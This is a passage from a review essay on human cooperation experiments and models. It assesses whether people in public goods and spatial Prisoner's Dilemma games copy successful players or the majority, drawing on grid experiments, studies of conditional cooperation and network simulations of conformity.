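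Copying the successful is also hard to identify in a public goods game. Everyone gets the same share of the pot, so the highest earner is whoever contributed least. Suppose four players start with 10 units each and contribute 2, 6, 8 and 8. Each gets 12 back, so they end the round with 20, 16, 14 and 14 units. If a player who gave 8 then contributes less, they may be copying success, or they may be refusing to give more than the least generous member.

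The test of conformity was also narrow, because it measured only whether players moved towards the group's average contribution. In the example, the average is 6 and the most common contribution is 8, so the statistical model would not count a player who kept contributing 8 as conforming.

### Neighbours on a grid

In 1992 Nowak and May ran a computer simulation in which players on a square grid each copied whichever neighbour had earned the most. Cooperators survived by forming clusters, which is the basic idea of network reciprocity. The simulation led to another group of experiments, which tested whether people also copy their highest-earning neighbour.

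Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, had people play a Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-person social dilemma, with their neighbours on a grid. Each session had 16 people on a 4 × 4 grid whose opposite edges joined, so everyone had four neighbours. In each round, players had to choose the same action against all four. If both players in a pair cooperated, each got 3, and if both defected, each got 1. If only one defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got nothing. After every round, players saw what their neighbours had done and earned. This is known as the Plön experiment, after the German town where its organisers worked.

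*Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010) placed 169 students in Madrid on a 13 × 13 grid with eight neighbours each. *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) recruited 1,229 students from 42 high schools in the Spanish region of Aragón. It placed 625 on a 25 × 25 grid with four neighbours each, and 604 on an irregular network with between two and 16 neighbours each. Theorists had expected irregular networks to be especially good for cooperation.

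Cooperation fell from above 50% to about 20% in Madrid. In Zaragoza it fell from around 60% to about 30%, and the curves for the grid and the irregular network were nearly identical. The experimenters also ran a control version in which everybody's neighbours changed after each round. In Madrid, cooperation in the control version stayed at about the level it had eventually reached with fixed neighbours. In Plön, where different people played the control version, cooperation fell in much the same way whether neighbours were fixed or changing.

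Grujić and colleagues repeated Nowak and May's simulation with the Madrid payoffs and grid size. When every simulated player copied their highest-earning neighbour, cooperation ended up either at zero or close to 100%, depending on how the simulation started. It never settled near 20%, so the Madrid students can't all have been consistently copying their highest-earning neighbour.

### Why defectors look like imitators

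*A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2014) compared the three grids and found that between 63% and 76% of choices matched what the most successful person in the neighbourhood had just done. At first sight, these decisions look like imitation.

With only two actions, however, many matches occur by chance, and they occur even more often when the same action nearly always wins. In Plön, a cooperator with k cooperating neighbours earned 3k, and a defector with equally many earned 3k + 4. The highest earner was therefore almost always a defector. Suppose this was so 95% of the time, and consider a player who ignores the neighbours entirely and defects in 75% of rounds. This player's choice matches the best neighbour's with probability

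0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.725

A player who copies nobody thus appears to imitate the best neighbour nearly three quarters of the time.

The researchers dealt with this by shuffling the players' positions on a computer while keeping each person's sequence of choices. Since the shuffled neighbours never saw one another, any match between them is accidental. In Madrid, the real players matched their best neighbour no more often than the shuffled ones did. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, applied the same test to all 400 players from Plön and found slightly more matching than chance would produce, a statistically significant difference. When the Madrid students explained their decisions in a questionnaire, none mentioned copying the best neighbour.

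People could still be imitating success in a looser way, as under the Fermi rule, where a larger payoff gap makes switching more likely but not certain. In Plön, players switched more often the further their payoff fell below that of the best-earning neighbour who had made the opposite choice. But in Zaragoza, the largest payoff gap players saw in their neighbourhood did not predict their next choice.

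Even the Plön result is ambiguous, because the payoff gap also depends on how many neighbours cooperated. Suppose a cooperator's highest-earning defecting neighbour earned 10. The cooperator earned 9 if three neighbours cooperated, a gap of 1, but 3 if only one did, a gap of 7. People who stop cooperating because few others cooperate will therefore mostly stop when the gap is large, even if they never look at anybody's earnings.

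### Moody conditional cooperation

The Madrid team found that a player's next move depended on how many neighbours had cooperated and on the player's own last move, a pattern they named moody conditional cooperation. Players who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again when more of their neighbours had cooperated. In the second series of rounds with fixed neighbours, their chance of cooperating again was above 50% if at least three of their eight neighbours had cooperated. Players who had just defected seldom cooperated next, and did so slightly less often when more neighbours had cooperated.

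The same pattern appeared in Plön and Zaragoza. The frequency-based learners in Groningen behaved similarly, in that cooperators responded to the others and defectors did not. The Groningen experiment used a different game, with random noise and a fee for information, so the asymmetry is unlikely to be caused by playing on a grid.

In the first series in Madrid, Grujić and colleagues classified 125 of the 169 students as moody conditional cooperators. Another 41 always or mostly defected whatever their neighbours did, and three always or mostly cooperated. By the second series, there were 91 moody conditional cooperators, 69 defectors and nine cooperators. A model in which everyone followed one average rule reproduced the overall level of cooperation, but only a model with these different types also reproduced the spread of earnings.

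Stable differences between people can produce part of the "moody" pattern, even though the word suggests that people's inclinations change after they defect. Suppose half the players cooperate 80% of the time, the other half cooperate 10% of the time, and nobody reacts to anything. Someone who has just cooperated probably belongs to the first half, so the chance that they cooperate next is 72%, compared with 23% for someone who has just defected.

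The Madrid team partly guarded against this by excluding the committed cooperators and defectors, and the remaining players still showed the pattern. Fixed habits also cannot explain why cooperators responded to their neighbours, a response that disappeared when the researchers shuffled the players' positions.

Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, modeled how such players would behave on different networks. Their model predicted that a mixture of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators would reach the same level of cooperation on any network, and the Zaragoza experiment confirmed this. The model did not predict the continued slow decline in cooperation, which they suspect happened because some conditional cooperators gradually turned into defectors.

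Why cooperators respond to their neighbours is less clear. In the Madrid control rounds, where neighbours changed every time, conditional cooperators no longer cooperated more after seeing cooperation, and if anything cooperated less. This suggests they had been reciprocating when their neighbours were fixed, since there is little point in rewarding neighbours one won't meet again. But in Plön people responded in the same way whether or not their neighbours changed. The results may differ because the Madrid students had already played many rounds with fixed neighbours, while the Plön control players were new to the game.

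Other accounts also fit the same data. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) explains the Zaragoza results with a model in which people weigh their own gain against a norm. Of the rules compared in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014), only learning from one's own payoffs reproduced all the experimental outcomes.

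### Hiding the neighbours' earnings

In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) tested whether people use others' earnings when deciding what to do by hiding those earnings from some players. The experiment, in Brussels, placed 144 people on 4 × 4 grids. After each of 50 rounds, 80 of them saw their neighbours' choices and earnings, and the other 64 saw only the choices. Mutual cooperation paid each player 5, and mutual defection paid each player 1. If only one player defected, the defector got 6 and the cooperator got nothing.

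In both conditions, cooperation fell from about 50% to about 30% within about ten rounds. The distributions of cooperation and earnings did not differ significantly between conditions. In a statistical model of individual choices, however, people who could see earnings cooperated less, by about 7 or 8 percentage points halfway through the game.

The clearest difference was in when people switched. Grujić and Lenaerts estimate that people who earned as much as their neighbours switched about 29% of the time, whether earnings were hidden or visible. With a gap of 10 points, they switched about 35% of the time if earnings were hidden and 44% if they were visible. The increase was more than twice as large when earnings were visible, so people did respond to what their neighbours earned. But the increase to 35% among people who could not see the gap is the artefact described above, in which a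 bad payoff accompanies a lack of cooperation.

These figures are less certain than they look. Grujić and Lenaerts treated each of the 7,200 decisions as a separate observation, but the decisions came from only nine sessions, in which players influenced one another. They also acknowledge that people may have reacted emotionally to being worse off than a neighbour. In the data, a cooperator who defects out of resentment is indistinguishable from one who copies a successful defector.

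Their estimates can also be turned into an adoption curve. When earnings were hidden, the probability of cooperating was about 0.215, plus 0.352 if the player had just cooperated, plus 0.027 for each cooperating neighbour. A player's own last move therefore mattered about three times as much as a change from no cooperating neighbours to four. If everyone has typical neighbours, the share of cooperators in the next round is

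p' = 0.215 + 0.462p

which settles at 40% from any starting point. When earnings were visible, the constant was 0.038 lower and cooperation settles at 33%. This straight line averages over cooperators and defectors, so it hides the difference between them. Still, the line is far too flat for a tipping point, which would need a slope above 1.

### Can the designs explain the disagreement?

The experiments differed in what people could see, what it cost and how much it could teach them:

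| Experiment | Others' choices | Others' earnings | Random noise in earnings | Sign of copying success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groningen | For a fee | For the same fee | Yes | Clear |
| Six-round public goods game | Free, as an average | Free, through the top earner's contribution | No | Weak |
| Plön | Free | Free | No | Slight and ambiguous |
| Madrid | Free | Free | No | No more than chance |
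| Zaragoza | Free | Free | No | None |
| Brussels | Free | Free for some, hidden from others | No | Moderate |

Noise probably explains part of the difference. In Groningen, a person's own earnings were an unreliable guide, so it made sense to look at what others earned. On the grids, players knew exactly what each combination of choices paid, so they could learn little about the game from their neighbours' earnings. This would explain the results in Madrid and Zaragoza but not in Brussels, where the payoff table stayed on the screen and people still reacted to their neighbours' earnings.

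The payoffs may explain the Brussels result. In Madrid and Zaragoza, a player got 7 for mutual cooperation, 10 for defecting against a cooperator and nothing otherwise. Defectors therefore earned no more than cooperators when no neighbour cooperated, and 3 more when one did (10 against 7). In Brussels, defectors earned 4 more in both cases (4 against 0, and 9 against 5), so the advantage of defecting was easier to notice there once cooperation had become rare. This explanation is only a conjecture, because the experiments differed in other ways too.

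The fee matters because it let researchers observe directly which information people preferred. In Groningen it bought only four facts, so people had to choose between seeing everyone's choices and seeing two people's success. When all the information is free, researchers have to infer what people used from correlated cues, since a group whose top earner contributes little usually has a low average contribution as well.

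The disagreement about conformity is also smaller than the results suggest. The six-round public goods game provided almost no evidence of conformity, while most consistent learners in Groningen looked at others' choices. But not all of those learners copied the majority. The defectors ignored the numbers they had paid to see, and a statistical model that averaged them with the cooperators would find only weak conformity.

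The Groningen experiment also does not contradict the finding that information about others tends to lower cooperation, because it compared groups that preferred different kinds of information and had no group that received no information. Frequency-based learners may have cooperated more only because they avoided looking at successful players. Seeing what others earned did not increase cooperation in any of these experiments, and in several it was associated with less. The evidence that copying success harms cooperation is therefore stronger than the evidence that copying the majority helps it.

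*Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* recommends experiments that control which information people get or record which information they ask for. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) separated information about others' decisions from information about one's own payoffs in public goods games. An experimenter could also isolate copying by showing people the choices of a different group, whose members they can neither reward nor punish. Varying the size of the majority in that group, while keeping its members' earnings the same, would show whether the response to majority size is S-shaped.

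Schultner and colleagues' participants learned from their own rewards whether to follow the majority or the successful. They chose between options such as coloured squares, and one person's choice did not reduce anyone else's reward. If people learn the same way in a social dilemma, playing it repeatedly could teach them to copy the successful, because they earn more by copying a defector.

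## Is conditional cooperation a form of conformity?

In Groningen, Madrid and Plön, people who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if more of the others had cooperated too. Economists call this conditional cooperation: contributing more when others contribute more, or seem likely to. It is conformity in the broad sense, but people may do it for reasons that have little to do with following a majority, and the response may be too weak to count as conformist transmission. If farmers dig because their neighbours dug for them, we can learn little about who will turn up at the canal from experiments in which people judge the length of lines.

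### A contribution for every average

In an ordinary game, researchers see only how a player responds to what the others actually did. In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001), Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr instead asked players in advance how they would respond to each possibility, a technique called the strategy method. Fischbacher and Gächter repeated the procedure with 140 students in Zurich in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (2009), using the four-player public goods game described earlier, in which every unit contributed returns 0.4 to each player.

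The students first chose an ordinary contribution. They then filled in a table with what they would give for each whole-number average, from 0 to 20, that the other three might contribute. A random draw picked one member of each group whose table would count. The ordinary contributions of the other three determined which row applied, so any row could cost the student money.

About 55% of the students were conditional cooperators, who contributed more when the others did. Another 23% were free riders, who wrote zero in every row, and 12% gave more as the others' average rose to a certain point, then gave less. The remaining 10% fitted none of these types. The tables did not differ significantly from those of 2001. Burton-Chellew and Guérin put the usual shares at 50–55% conditional cooperators and 20–30% free riders.

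Averaged over all students, the schedule was

own contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × others' average

so people gave about 1 unit when the others gave nothing, 5 when they gave 10, and 9.5 when they gave 20. This is an adoption curve for amounts, and its slope is less than half that of exact matching. If everyone followed it and responded to the previous round, contributions would settle at 0.956/0.575, or 1.7 units, from any starting point. It has no tipping point.

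### Four reasons for a rising schedule

Someone who contributes more when others do may want to return a kindness. They may be following the others' example, because they think it is expected of them or that the others know better. They may be trying to keep the others giving, which in a repeated game can earn more money even for someone who cares about nothing else. Or they may misunderstand the game and think that, when others contribute, they earn more by contributing than by holding back, as they would in a stag hunt.

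These reasons predict different behaviour when researchers change who "the others" are. The table shows when each of them would still make people give more as others give more:

| Reason | Groupmates, in a game played once | People outside the group | Computers that choose at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning a kindness | Yes | No | No |
| Following an example | Yes | Yes | Unlikely |
| Keeping the others giving | No | No | No |
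| Misunderstanding the game | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |

The strategy method rules out only the wish to keep others giving, because the students filled in their tables for a single game.

### The example of an outsider

Researchers can rule out repayment as a motive by showing people the contributions of a group that cannot benefit them, as Bardsley and Sausgruber did in 2005. People owe this group nothing, so any response to its contributions must have another cause.

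Isler and Gächter (2021), in *Conforming with Peers in Honesty and Cooperation*, used a similar separation with 815 people online. Participants had $1 each, which they could keep or share with a partner. They got $2 each if both shared and $1 each if both kept. If only one shared, that person got nothing and the other got $3. Participants stated in advance how they would respond to each choice their partner could make. About 71% would share with a partner who shared, but only 10% with a partner who kept the money.

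Next, 329 of the participants saw both answers given by someone other than their partner and could revise their own. Of those who saw someone who would always keep the money, 19% became less cooperative, compared with 11% of a control group who saw no one else's answers. Of those who saw someone willing to share in one of the two cases, 9% became more cooperative, compared with 4% of the control group. Only 20 people saw someone who would always share, too few to tell whether this had an effect.

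An outsider's example therefore changed the answers of about 5 to 8 people in 100, while the partner's own choice made a difference of 60 percentage points. The comparison is rough, because participants had already committed to an answer and saw only one outsider, but it suggests that following an example accounts for a fairly small part of conditional cooperation. Bad examples also had more effect than good ones. Relative to the control group, an outsider who was less cooperative than expected led about 12 people in 100 to give a less cooperative answer, and one who was more cooperative than expected led about 6 in 100 to give a more cooperative one.

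Isler and Gächter also tested whether people who follow others in one matter also do so in another. In each of 40 rounds, participants thought of a digit and could claim 50 cents if a computer drew the same one. Nobody could check their claims. Honest players would have claimed about four matches, but the average was 10.8. Halfway through, participants in the main group saw how many matches another person had claimed. Those who had revised their answers about sharing then changed their number of claims by 2.30 on average, while the others changed theirs by 1.59. The control group showed no such difference.

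Isler and Gächter conclude that conformity may be a general trait. But they counted any change as conformity, including a change away from the other person's behaviour. The control group saw no one else's answers about sharing, yet 15% of them revised their own, compared with 18% of the main group. Most of the 60 people counted as conformists might therefore have changed their minds anyway.

### Seeing who gives what

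In *When in Rome*, Carpenter (2004) tested whether free riding spreads faster when people can see how common it is. His model combines payoffs and conformity, much like the later model by Molleman and colleagues. In his example, which weights the two equally, free riding dies out if it starts below 37.5%, but above 62.5% it spreads faster than it would through payoffs alone.

In the experiment, 165 people played ten rounds in groups of five, which Carpenter reshuffled after every round. Players saw only their group's total contribution in half the sessions, and also saw each member's contribution in the other half. Contributions started at about half of the endowment in both, but free riding then grew faster when people saw individual contributions. Their behaviour also became more uniform. By the last round, the variance of the amounts they kept was 29.5, compared with 56.5 among people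 who saw only totals.

According to Carpenter, conditional cooperation cannot explain this decline, because it makes no sense to punish new groupmates for what earlier ones did. But people who have just met free riders have reason to expect less from the next group, and may give less without wanting to punish anyone. Fischbacher and Gächter, who also reshuffled groups every round, found this kind of adjustment.

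Carpenter's estimates suggest that seeing individual contributions had little effect on how strongly people responded to free riders. People kept more after meeting more free riders even when they saw only totals, which Carpenter considers too little information for conformity. Seeing individual contributions made this response only 5% to 11% stronger, depending on how he defined a free rider. Players who saw them could also work out that the lowest contributors had earned the most, so they may have been copying success.

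### More than proportional?

None of this shows whether people respond disproportionately to a majority of cooperators. Natsumeda, Yokota and Nakanishi (2023) tested this in *Can Conformity Bias Transcend Domain Specificity Under Social Dilemma Situations?* with 159 people in Japan and 14 everyday dilemmas, such as giving blood, picking up litter and saving electricity. For each dilemma, participants said whether they would cooperate if none, three, six or all nine of the other group members did.

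On average, 48% of people said they would cooperate if nobody else did, 56% if a third did, 65% if two thirds did and 74% if everyone did. A straight line fitted these answers better than either of two curves, and an index of disproportionate copying was zero. The slope was only 0.26, so if people behaved this way, cooperation would settle at about 65% whatever its starting level. However, people were answering about imagined situations and may have had different groups in mind.

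Natsumeda and colleagues also gave participants a questionnaire on their general tendency to conform. In the litter scenario, how strongly people responded to others correlated at 0.29 with their answers about relying on others for information, and at 0.18 with their answers about meeting others' expectations. Responding to cooperators may therefore have a little in common with conformity in other matters.

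According to a progress report in KAKEN, Japan's database of publicly funded research, two further experiments by the team did find a disproportionate response in social dilemmas. The team could not yet explain the difference. In *同調を促すのは対立なのか、災害なのか* ("Is it conflict or disaster that promotes conformity?"), Natsumeda and Nakanishi (2026) asked 452 people whether they would donate 1,000 yen in an imagined group. In one version, members gained 200 yen if donations passed a threshold and lost 200 yen otherwise. In two others, the outcome depended on whether their group donated more than a rival group.

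All three versions produced an S-shaped response, with an index between 1.46 and 1.71. If nobody donated when no one else did and everybody donated when all others did, an index of 1.71 would mean that 21% donated when a third of the others did, and 79% when two thirds did. In every version, significantly less than a third of participants donated when a third of the others did.

The S-shape need not come from a bias towards the majority, because the payoffs in these situations jump at a threshold. A donation is wasted if the group falls far short of the threshold, and it matters most when the group is close. Someone who cares only about the result could therefore also respond more than proportionally. This would not explain the team's two earlier positive results if those experiments used ordinary social dilemmas.

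### Why contributions fall

Contributions usually decline when people play a public goods game repeatedly, and researchers disagree about whether conditional cooperation explains the decline. The students in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment also played ten rounds with changing groupmates. In each round, they estimated what the others would give before seeing the results. Average contributions fell from about 8 units to about 2.

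Students' new expectation of what others would give was about 57% of their old expectation plus 42% of what the others had just given, plus 0.1. These weights add up to almost 1, so expectations fall only if contributions do. What students gave depended both on this expectation and on the contribution their own table listed for it.

If everyone gave exactly what they expected the others to give, contributions would stay close to where they started, as Fischbacher and Gächter confirmed by simulation. When they used the students' actual contribution tables instead, contributions fell much as they had in the experiment. The decline was nearly the same when every simulated player had the average table, so free riders are needed to explain it only towards the end. People give a little less than they expect from others, who notice, lower their own expectations and give less in turn. Together, the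 published estimates imply that expectations fall by about 11% a round. If expectations start at 10 units, they reach 3.5 by the tenth round, while contributions fall from 7.4 to 2.5.

Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, offer a different explanation. They think many people contribute at first because they are unsure what pays, and then learn from their own earnings that giving costs them money. Learning this should be harder when other people's choices have a large effect on those earnings. In the irrigation example, Kim's own decision changes her income by $2, but her three neighbours' decisions can change it by $24. She could easily contribute in a year when they do, withhold in a year when they don't, and wrongly conclude that contributing pays.

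Burton-Chellew and West measure a player's influence as the share of the possible range of payoffs that is under the player's own control. If each unit contributed returns r to every one of n players, with r below 1,

influence = (1 − r)/[(1 − r) + r(n − 1)]

This is 2/26, or 8%, for Kim and 0.6/1.8, or 33%, for a student in Zurich. Learning should therefore be faster in smaller groups and when the return r is lower.

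Burton-Chellew and West had 216 people put coins into a "black box" that returned a varying number of coins. The players did not know that the output depended on what others put in, so they could be neither kind nor conformist. When players had 43% influence over their own payoffs, contributions fell from 46% to 15% of the endowment over 16 rounds. When they had 11% or 12% influence, contributions ended slightly above half of the endowment. Burton-Chellew and West then compared 237 ordinary public goods games, which had 17,940 participants in total. Contributions started at 49% on average and fell by 2.4 percentage points per round, and they fell faster in games where players had more influence over their own payoffs.

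If people simply match one another, group size and the return should make no difference. Burton-Chellew and West tested several other accounts based on fairness or generosity, and none predicted the rates of decline as well. They assumed the same mix of conditional cooperators and free riders in every game. But a conditional cooperator might match others more closely when giving is cheaper, which would also slow the decline at high returns. They did test a similar account, that people are more patient with free riders when contributions do more good, but it fitted less well.

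Ten further games are harder to reconcile with generosity or an accurate understanding of the rules. Each unit given returned more than one unit to the giver, so both selfish and generous players should have given everything, but players initially gave only 66%.

### Separating the two kinds of feedback

Most experiments show players what the others gave and what they themselves earned, and the two usually fall together. Burton-Chellew and Guérin varied the feedback they gave 616 people in Lausanne, who played nine rounds in fixed groups of four. Contributions fell from 49% to 18% among those who saw only their own earnings, and from 47% to 29% among those who saw only what their groupmates gave. Among those who saw both, contributions fell 1.5 percentage points per round faster than among those who saw only what their groupmates gave. People who understood the game could have calculated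 their earnings from their groupmates' contributions, so the faster decline is strong evidence that some were learning how the game worked. Seeing their earnings might also have made them think more about money.

The evidence that social information has a negligible effect is weaker. Contributions fell by 1.9 points per round among people who saw only their groupmates' contributions, and by about 1 point among those who saw nothing. The difference was not significant, but only 21 groups saw nothing. The confidence interval for the effect of social information runs from slowing the decline by 0.45 points per round to speeding it up by 2.17, so it does not rule out a substantial effect.

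Burton-Chellew and Guérin also had each participant play one round with computers that chose at random. Although giving could help nobody, 82% gave something, and the average contribution was 41% of the endowment. When participants were later asked whether someone who wants to earn the most in a single round should take the others' contributions into account, 25% correctly said no and 53% said yes. These shares are close to the usual shares of free riders and conditional cooperators, so a rising schedule could reflect a mistaken belief about how to earn the most. When asked about their motives, 54% said they had wanted to make as much money as possible, and 28% said they had wanted to avoid unequal outcomes.

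Fischbacher and Gächter had tried to rule out confusion by starting the game only after every student had correctly answered ten questions about the payoffs. But when Burton-Chellew and Guérin used the same questions in French, giving the answers to anyone who failed twice, most participants still misunderstood which choice earned the most. Someone who can calculate a payoff from an example may still not notice that giving always costs money.

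Fischbacher and Gächter have two better replies. The first is that students who filled in their tables after ten rounds of play gave much the same answers as those who filled them in beforehand, although ten rounds should have cleared up some of the confusion. Burton-Chellew and Guérin, however, cite a later experiment in which conditional cooperation decreased with experience. Fischbacher and Gächter's second reply is that contributions recovered when the game restarted in a 1988 experiment by the economist James Andreoni. People who had only learned that giving costs money would have had no reason to start giving again.

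Imperfect matching and learning from one's own earnings probably both contribute to the decline in cooperation. Fischbacher and Gächter's calculation holds whatever the reason people match others imperfectly, even if half of them think they are playing a stag hunt. But it does not explain why cooperation declines faster when people see their own earnings. Learning from those earnings explains the faster decline, but it cannot easily explain why cooperation recovers after a restart.

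### High and low paths in Honduras

Under conformist transmission, cooperation should rise in some groups and fall in others, rather than slowly decline towards free riding. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025) reports a pattern closer to this. In 134 Honduran villages, 2,591 people played ten rounds of a public goods game in fixed, anonymous groups of five. Each player had 12 lempiras per round, in a region where people typically earn about 50 a day, and the experimenters doubled the pot and shared it equally.

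The average contribution fell only from just over 7 lempiras to about 6, but individual contributions diverged. A statistical model sorted people into a low state, averaging 4.1 lempiras, and a high state, averaging 9.1. People in the low state had a 99% chance of staying there from one round to the next, and those in the high state had a 97% chance. Villages where about 60% of players started above 5.75 lempiras had even odds of ending with high contributions, and villages with a larger share usually did. Papamichalis and colleagues call this share a critical mass.

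Stable differences between people could produce the same figure. Of the players who gave at least 6 lempiras in the first round, 69% also did so in the last, compared with 18% of those who started lower. Suppose these rates apply to everyone, whatever their groupmates do. If a share s of a village starts high, the share that finishes high is

0.69s + 0.18(1 − s)

which is more than half when s is above 63%. If a village counts as high when most of its players finish high, a "critical mass" of roughly 60% therefore appears even if nobody influences anybody.

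The changes from round to round do not look like a tipping point either. On average, people who gave less than 5.75 lempiras gave more in the next round, and people who gave more than that gave less. If 5.75 were a tipping point, people below it would have given even less and people above it even more. Papamichalis and colleagues explain the split with a model in which people dislike giving the same amount as their groupmates gave in the previous round. This aversion is the opposite of conformity, and without it the model has a single stable contribution.

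Their estimates of how much people respond to their groupmates also conflict. In one model, the others' previous contributions had almost no effect. In another, people gave one lempira more for each extra lempira the others had given on average. The second estimate uses what the same groupmates gave two rounds earlier to predict what they gave in the previous round. It is valid only if those older contributions, which the player also knew about, did not separately affect what the player gave.

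Even if the larger estimate is right, a slope of 1 means matching others in proportion, which is not conformist transmission. The slope also cannot show whether players were following an example or returning a kindness, because each player saw the contributions of the same people whose contributions benefited them.

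## Does conformity help cooperators on a network?

Most models that combine conformity with payoffs assume that anyone may meet anyone. But farmers along a canal work beside the same few neighbours every year, and probably copy them too. Modellers represent this as a network, in which people play with and imitate only those they are linked to.

Even without conformity, a network can sustain cooperation through network reciprocity, because clustered cooperators mostly meet one another. Suppose two linked cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns T from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are 0. On a square grid where everyone has four neighbours, a cooperator on a straight border between cooperators and defectors has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3, while the defector opposite has one and earns T. If T is 1.2 and players copy their highest-earning neighbour, the defector will start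 to cooperate. But a lone defector inside the block of cooperators has four cooperating neighbours and earns 4.8, so those neighbours will start to defect. Clustering therefore protects cooperators best when few defectors have several cooperating neighbours.

### Smoothing the border

*Conformity enhances network reciprocity in evolutionary social dilemmas* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) adds conformists to this game. A fixed share ρ of the players almost always do what most of their four neighbours do, and toss a coin if the neighbours are evenly split. The others compare earnings with one random neighbour and copy that neighbour with a probability set by a steep Fermi rule (β = 10). Half the players cooperate at the start.

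Without conformists, 64% of players end up cooperating when T = 1, and nobody does when T is above 1.037. A gain of 4% from exploiting a cooperator is enough to end cooperation. With enough conformists, cooperators dominate up to a T of about 1.5. In one run on a grid of 100 by 100 players, with T = 1.45 and 81% conformists, defectors took over almost everywhere at first, but one compact cluster of cooperators survived and later grew to cover nearly the whole grid.

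Conformists smooth the edges of clusters of cooperators. A conformist cooperator who sticks out from the edge of a cluster has three defecting neighbours, and so switches to defecting. A conformist defector in a notch in the edge has three cooperating neighbours, and so switches to cooperating. As the bumps and notches disappear, few defectors are left with several cooperators to exploit. Szolnoki and Perc compare this to surface tension, which pulls a drop of water into a smooth shape. The smoothing requires conformist transmission, since linear copying would leave the borders ragged.

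Smoothing alone does not favour cooperation, because conformists smooth the edges of defecting clusters just as well as those of cooperating ones. The players who compare payoffs determine which way the border between the two moves.

### Which way the border moves

Suppose nearly everyone is a conformist and the border between cooperators and defectors is straight except for one step, where a row of cooperators ends and defectors continue the row. The last cooperator and the first defector in this row each have two cooperating and two defecting neighbours. If both are conformists, each switches strategy with probability 1/2 when their turn comes. The step therefore moves randomly back and forth, and neither side gains on average.

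Now suppose the defector at the step compares payoffs. This player earns 2T, while a cooperating neighbour in the row behind earns 3. By the Fermi rule, the defector copies this neighbour with probability 1/(1 + e^(−10(3 − 2T))). The conformist cooperator at the step still defects with probability 1/2, so cooperation gains the difference between these two probabilities.

If instead the cooperator at the step compares payoffs, this player earns 2 and the defector next in the row earns 2T. The cooperator defects with probability 1/(1 + e^(−10(2T − 2))), while the conformist defector starts to cooperate with probability 1/2. When Szolnoki and Perc add the two cases, the halves cancel and the net gain for cooperation is

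1/(1 + e^(−10(3 − 2T))) − 1/(1 + e^(−10(2T − 2)))

The gain is zero when 3 − 2T = 2T − 2, so T = 1.25. It is about 0.12 at T = 1.1 and about −0.12 at T = 1.4. Cooperators advance as long as the defector at the step has more to gain by switching than the cooperator.

The estimate explains why cooperation can spread even though defectors earn more from each cooperator they meet. But it puts the limit on T too low, since cooperators in the simulations still win at T = 1.45. It counts only the most likely changes at one kind of step. The simulated limit is about 1.5, and at T = 1.5 the defector at the step earns as much as the cooperator behind it (2T = 3). That may be why cooperation fails there, but it could be a coincidence.

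If everyone is a conformist (ρ = 1), nobody looks at payoffs, so from an even start cooperation and defection are equally likely to take over. Cooperation then averages 0.5 because everyone cooperates in about half of the runs and nobody does in the other half. At intermediate values of T, cooperation is therefore highest when most players conform but some compare payoffs.

Szolnoki and Perc found the same pattern in a stricter game, in which a cooperator who meets a defector loses something. Clustering alone can sustain almost no cooperation in that game once T exceeds 1. The grid is essential to the result. They calculate that cooperation would never average more than 50% in a well-mixed population with the same fixed conformists.

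### Hubs that follow their neighbours

Everyone on a grid has the same number of neighbours, which is rarely true of people. In a scale-free network, most people have a few links and a small number of hubs have very many. *Conformity Hinders the Evolution of Cooperation on Scale-Free Networks* (Peña, Volken and colleagues, 2009) compared such networks with rings, where each person is linked to the nearest people on either side. The study simulated 10,000 players in the same game, each of whom followed the local majority with probability γ and otherwise imitated in proportion to the payoff difference.

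On rings, conformity increased cooperation even when cooperators began as a minority. In the well-mixed models, by contrast, conformity always works against a minority. Cooperators on a ring can be rare overall but still be the majority in some neighbourhoods, where conformity helps them.

On scale-free networks, conformity often reduced cooperation. Without conformity, these networks support far more cooperation than rings do, because a hub earns the total from its many links and its neighbours imitate it. When a hub defects, its neighbours copy it and its earnings fall. In one run, the share of cooperators around the largest hub fell to about 30% before the hub copied a cooperator. Its neighbours then began cooperating too, which raised its earnings and made it less likely to switch back. Hubs tend to end up cooperating because only a cooperating hub gains when others imitate it.

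A hub that sometimes conforms can lose this position. Suppose a cooperating hub has 50 neighbours and 20 of them cooperate, so it earns 20. A defector with four links earns at most 5.4 when T = 1.35, so a hub that compares payoffs will not copy it. Under Peña and colleagues' conformist rule, a player picks a random neighbour and, if that neighbour is in the majority, copies them with a probability equal to the majority's lead. Here defection leads by (30 − 20)/50, or 20%, and the hub picks a defector 60% of the time. If γ is 0.1, the hub switches to defection with probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 1.2% in each round. Over a hundred rounds with the same neighbourhood, the chance that it switches at some point is about 70%.

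In one simulated run with γ = 0.1, most neighbours of a cooperating hub defected early on. The hub defected too after about a hundred rounds, and soon no cooperators were left around it. Cooperation usually drops at first, before clusters have formed.

Scale-free networks with an average of eight links per player supported no more cooperation than rings when γ was 0.2 or more. At T = 1.35, about 90% of players cooperated without conformity, but with it, each run quickly ended with everyone cooperating or everyone defecting. Starting with 55% cooperators instead of 45% could change the outcome. However, conformity did not reduce cooperation when T was small, and in networks with an average of four links per player, it raised cooperation at every T as long as γ was below 0.3.

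### Dividing by links, or sparing the leaders

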